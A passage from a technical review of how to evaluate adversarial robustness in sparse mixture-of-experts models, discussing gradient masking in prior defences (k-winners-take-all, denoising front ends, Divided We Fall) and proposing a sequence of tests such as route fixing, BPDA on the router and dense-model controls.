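On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 that kept a tenth of its activation values had 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack Xiao and colleagues tried, while the same network with the usual activation function had 0%. After adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. Xiao and colleagues saw no sign of masking, because transfer attacks did less damage than gradient attacks. But they ran no query attacks, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half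 the time.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, at least ten times as many as in the original tests. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find harmful inputs by chance. They then plotted the model's output along a random direction. The output stayed roughly constant over a tiny distance, jumped, and levelled off again, all within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient was accurate on each plateau but gave no information about the next jump.

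Their successful attack estimated the slope over a much wider region. At each of 100 steps, it used 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the budget. This required about 2 million model evaluations per image. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

The new activation had therefore made adversarial training far less effective. If the attack used in training fails to find harmful inputs, the model can't learn to resist them. The same could happen to a routed model if its router keeps the training attack from finding such inputs.

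The published formula for this attack averages the network's exact gradients at the random points, but the text describes estimating the slope from differences in the loss. This matters for routing because, in the earlier two-expert example, only the loss-based method detects the jump at the routing boundary. The attack probably used losses, because the formula also divides by the standard deviation of the noise, which makes sense for loss differences but not for an average of gradients.

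### Where the analogy with routing fails

Top-k routing uses the same selection rule as k-winners-take-all, but on a very different scale. In a ResNet-18 adapted to CIFAR-10's small images, an early layer produces 64 × 32 × 32 = 65,536 values, and k-winners-take-all keeps 6,553 of them. So many values are near the cut-off that almost any change to the input alters the selection.

Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wider layer with random weights, a smaller input change is enough to alter which outputs are selected. The theorem covers small changes only if the layer has many more outputs than inputs. A router usually has far fewer outputs than inputs (Time-MoE's routers have eight outputs), so the theorem gives no reason to expect its routing boundaries to be as dense as the selection boundaries in such a layer.

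Routing also differs from k-winners-take-all in the number and size of its jumps. When two values swap places in k-winners-take-all, they are almost equal, and the swap changes one of thousands of contributions to the next layer. A router that switches experts replaces the output of a whole sub-network. A routed model is therefore likely to have fewer jumps, but a single jump can have a much larger effect.

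Averaging over random changes across the whole budget defeats k-winners-take-all because the changes cross many small jumps and the overall trend remains visible. A routed model might instead have one important boundary in a direction that random changes almost never take, as in the example with 128 inputs. The same attack could then fail, and PGD's loss would rise smoothly instead of fluctuating.

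### A differentiable model that masks its gradients

Masking can occur without jumps. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of a trained classifier. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the front end on attacked images for at most one pass through the data, with a very low learning rate. The front end barely altered the images. It was fully differentiable and had a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through.

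They bypassed the front end with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues had introduced. The attacker runs the real model forwards but replaces the troublesome part with a simpler function when computing the gradient. Here the attacker could treat the front end as if it left the image unchanged.

The table shows accuracy in percent, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each ensemble picks one of three models at random every time it computes an output or a gradient. The AutoAttack column covers only gradient attacks for the single models but includes Square Attack for the ensembles.

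| Model with front end | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 88 | 75 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 82 | 79 | 48 | 21 | 62 | 0 |
| Ensemble of ResNet-18s, CIFAR-10 | 91 | 89 | 70 | 74 | 64 | 3 |
| Ensemble of vision transformers, ImageNet | 82 | 80 | 63 | 69 | 68 | 0 |

Square Attack exposed the masking on CIFAR-10 but only partly on the larger ImageNet images, and it did much worse against the ensembles. An ensemble of ResNet-18s without front ends also kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, although PGD reduced it to 2%. The ensembles' randomness blocked Square Attack, which relies on queries, and the front ends blocked PGD, which relies on gradients, so ensembles with front ends resisted both. One ensemble of adversarially trained classifiers kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack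 but only 18.2% under an attack computed without the front ends.

Boytsov and colleagues also checked the gradients for numerical faults. None was infinite or undefined, and only 10–30% of the values were small. Their results show that a smooth router can mask gradients even when the gradient passing through it appears numerically sound. The results also suggest caution about models with random routing, such as Han and colleagues' mixture with a randomised gate, because a query attack may fail on them for reasons other than robustness.

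### Population search on rounded inputs

An attacker who doesn't trust the gradient can also develop many candidate inputs at once. *MoCo-EA* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps 30 candidate changes to an image, selects the most harmful and combines them in pairs. For each pair, it draws a curve from one change to the other and uses a few gradient steps to bend the curve towards more harmful inputs. It takes new candidates from points along this curve, so they still depend on gradients.

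One test of MoCo-EA used a classifier that first rounds every pixel to the nearest fifth of the full range, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Among CIFAR-10 images that the classifier had labeled correctly, PGD succeeded on 13.5% and MoCo-EA on 53.8%. On a sample of 100 ImageNet images, the success rates were 17% for PGD and 32% for MoCo-EA.

If the gradient is exactly zero, the curve stays a straight line, and the new candidates are weighted averages of their parents plus random noise. MoCo-EA's success on rounded images must therefore come mostly from mixing and selection.

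The comparison has two weaknesses. AutoAttack succeeded on 0% of the CIFAR-10 images, less than PGD, although it normally includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient, so that run probably malfunctioned. Kim and colleagues also don't report results for the obvious adaptive attack, which would ignore the rounding when computing the gradient.

On a routed model, a population could help by keeping candidates on several routes, but the candidates have to reach those routes first. In the 128-input example, almost all random candidates would start with expert A, and any average of those would also be routed to expert A.

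### Checklists and tests of the attack itself

In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist based on experience with broken defences. They recommend increasing the allowed perturbation until accuracy falls to the level of guessing, trying at least 10,000 random changes per input, and running an attack that uses only the model's final answers. They also recommend confirming that the attack defeats a similar model without the defence. An input should count as broken if any attack breaks it, because averaging across attacks can hide inputs on which only one succeeded.

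The checklist comes with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass them all, and some of the strongest defences known at the time failed at least one.

AutoAttack automates part of the check for gradient masking. It includes Square Attack, which queries the model without using its gradients and so can still succeed if the gradient attacks all fail for the same reason. AutoAttack's version for randomised models leaves out Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added it back to test their ensembles, but the evaluation still greatly overstated robustness.

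*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor et al., 2022) proposes six measurements that automatically flag faults in an attack's search for harmful inputs. An attack may, for example, find a harmful input but return a later, harmless one. PGD may have had a similar problem in the Time-MoE study.

Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, slightly modify a model so that every test input is guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that can't find those examples is too weak to test the original model's robustness. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original evaluation failed this test.

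### Divided We Fall

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2025) propose a mixture-of-experts defence in *Divided We Fall* and deny that it masks gradients. The defence combines nine ResNet-18 classifiers. One first trains on clean images, four on images attacked with FGSM, and four on images attacked with PGD. The whole system then trains together on all three kinds of image. The router gives every expert some weight for every image, so there are no routing boundaries.

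The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. The budget is 0.03 for FGSM and 8/255, or about 0.031, for PGD.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps and 3 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 92.4 | 41.0 | 37.7 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
| ResNet-18, trained against PGD | 88.0 | 41.5 | 58.7 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| AdvMoE | 88.3 | 40.9 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 42.5 |
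| Divided We Fall | 91.2 | 74.8 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 64.2 |

Meymani and Razavi-Far give three main reasons for ruling out masking. Their attacks differentiate through the router and all the experts, accuracy falls steadily as the attacks get stronger, and the model has no randomness at test time.

None of these reasons is enough to rule out gradient masking. Boytsov's front end was also fully differentiable, and its accuracy fell as the budget grew, though more slowly than it should have. In the two-expert example, PGD's loss also rises steadily with the budget, even though PGD misses the true maximum. Determinism rules out only masking caused by randomness.

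The paper's "adaptive" attack averages the gradient over the model's randomness, using one sample. The model has no randomness, so this is ordinary PGD with 100 steps.

A more serious problem is that PGD seems to have been too weak. It left the undefended ResNet-18 with 37% accuracy, whereas 50-step PGD with the same budget reduced the undefended ResNet-18 of Boytsov and colleagues to 0%. It also lowered the accuracy of the ResNet-18 trained against PGD less than single-step FGSM did, despite having a slightly larger budget. The budgets for the two attacks may have been measured on different pixel scales.

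On the SVHN street-number dataset, AdvMoE's accuracy fell from 47.2% under 10 steps of PGD to 42.7% under 50 steps and 8.3% under 100. Either one of the runs contains an error or 50 steps were far too few to test that model properly. The new defence lost only 0.1 points between 50 and 100 steps.

Meymani and Razavi-Far left query and transfer attacks for future work, reasoning that white-box accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under weaker attackers. That is guaranteed only for the best possible white-box attack, and their PGD attack might be failing. The defence may still be more robust than its rivals, since most of its experts were trained on attacked images, but its 64% accuracy is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy.

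A properly run attack should pass checks like these on any model. For example, more steps or a larger budget should never reduce the damage. An attack that fails a check is faulty, but one that passes may still have faults that the check doesn't test for.

### Testing the gradient and the search in a top-k model

The precedents suggest a sequence of tests for a sparse model such as Time-MoE. An evaluator can begin by comparing the gradient with measured changes in the loss. For a direction $u$ and a very small distance $h$, the two should agree:

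$$\frac{L(x+hu) - L(x-hu)}{2h} \approx \nabla L(x)^\top u.$$

If they disagree, the code is probably returning a wrong gradient, perhaps because someone detached the router or left its noise on. The evaluator should use high-precision arithmetic, since rounding errors could otherwise exceed such small differences.

The evaluator then increases $h$ towards the size of the budget. If the two sides start to differ, the gradient is correct but misleading at the scale of the attack. Dense models can show this too, so it helps to record whether the route changed between the two points.

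The test's result depends on the direction chosen. In the 128-input example, changing all the inputs together by 0.5 gives a slope of +1.0, while the gradient predicts −0.1. The test should therefore include broad patterns such as wavelets.

Next, the evaluator reruns PGD with random starts and step sizes from 1% to 100% of the budget, keeping the best point found. If a different step size makes PGD as effective as SimBA, the original settings were the problem. If only distant random starts help, the gradient at the clean input was misleading, but a more thorough PGD can overcome this.

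Restarts that end at very different losses indicate a loss surface with many separate peaks. In dense classifiers, Mądry and colleagues found that the final losses clustered tightly. If no change to the attack improves it, the model may be robust, or its harmful inputs may lie where random starts almost never land.

### Following and fixing the route

The third test counts routing changes at every step of both attacks. If SimBA's adversarial inputs use the same experts as the clean inputs, routing boundaries probably don't explain its success. If they use routes that PGD never reached, gradient masking becomes more plausible, but the change of route may be a side effect of the attack rather than the reason it succeeded.

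The routing changes PGD causes are harder to interpret. If the route changes at nearly every step and the loss doesn't rise, successive steps may be attacking different experts. If the route never changes, the router could still be why the attack fails, because PGD may be moving away from the important boundary, as in the 128-input example.

Fixing the route can show whether a change of experts caused an attack's success or only accompanied it. The evaluator picks an input on which SimBA did much more damage than PGD, then reruns SimBA's perturbed version with every layer forced to use the experts selected for the clean input. If the damage disappears, SimBA succeeded by switching experts. If it remains, something else is probably responsible, although experts can also produce poor outputs on vectors that the router would not normally send them. This test needs just one extra run per input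 and no new attack.

The evaluator can also compute a PGD attack with the route fixed and test the resulting perturbation on the unmodified model. On the CIFAR-10 mixture of Zhang, Xu and colleagues, the comparable attack did far more damage than PGD on the whole model. A similar increase on Time-MoE would show that the router's response had misdirected PGD. Fixing only the choice of experts, and then the gate weights as well, would show which of the two had misdirected it.

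### Giving PGD the missing information

The fifth test applies BPDA to the router. The model selects its top k experts as usual when it runs forwards, but the attacker computes the gradient as if the layer had produced

$$\tilde y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{(\tau)}(x)\, E_i(x), \qquad p_i^{(\tau)}(x) = \frac{\exp(s_i(x)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j(x)/\tau)}.$$

This gradient includes the outputs of all the experts. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight spreads among them. The attacker has to run every expert, which is four times as many as usual in Time-MoE and 56 times as many in Kimi K3.

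Athalye and colleagues found that attackers often need to keep the real forward pass and approximate only the backward pass. Approximating both was much less effective against one defence and useless against another. The smooth attack by Zhang, Xu and colleagues used a smooth model for both passes, which may be why it did only slightly more damage than ordinary PGD.

If PGD succeeds more often with the substitute gradient than with the exact one, the exact gradient lacked useful information about the unchosen experts. If it doesn't, the temperature may be too low, as with the steep sigmoid in the two-expert example, so the evaluator should try several temperatures before drawing a conclusion.

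The sixth test adds a routing loss, so that PGD maximises $L + \lambda R$, where $R$ rewards a chosen change of route. Time-MoE has too many routes to try them all, but the evaluator can define $R$ to favour the experts that SimBA's harmful inputs used. The evaluator should try a wide range of values for $\lambda$, because the small weight that Puigcerver and colleagues used could barely affect their attack.

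If this attack is more effective than PGD with the same steps and restarts but without $R$, a gradient attack could reach the harmful inputs, but the ordinary loss led it elsewhere. If it is no more effective, the chosen routes may be harmless or $R$ may be hard to maximise.

### Large query attacks and a dense control

The query attacks should now be compared with the strongest gradient attack so far instead of plain PGD. They also need far more queries than they had in the Time-MoE study. ZOO would need at least 300 × 129 = 38,700 queries to estimate as many gradients as PGD used there. The evaluator should vary the probe distance and project every result back into the perturbation budget.

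If a query attack succeeds on many inputs where every gradient attack fails, some masking remains. The case for robustness is stronger when the query attack fails too, but it is not conclusive, because both kinds of attack can fail on a model with almost no robustness, as they did on the randomised ensembles of Boytsov and colleagues.

An idea from Zimmermann and colleagues can be used to check the attacks. The evaluator adds an expert with badly wrong outputs to a copy of the model and adjusts the router to select it only in a known region within the attack's perturbation budget. If an attack misses this region, its failure on the original model is poor evidence that the original has no such region.

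Finally, the evaluator repeats the attacks on two dense models, one with the same computation per input as the sparse model and one with the same total number of parameters. A third control could keep the router but use all the experts, which removes the routing boundaries. Training each model several times would show how much the results vary by chance.

The most useful figure for each model is how much more damage the strongest attack does than plain PGD. If this gap is large only in the sparse model, its routing is masking the gradient. If all the models have a similar gap, the cause is something they share.

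Robustness is measured separately, by the damage from the strongest attack on each model. If the sparse model suffers less than the dense ones, it is more robust, at least against these attacks. If it suffers more, and holding its route fixed removes the difference, the router is an extra weakness.
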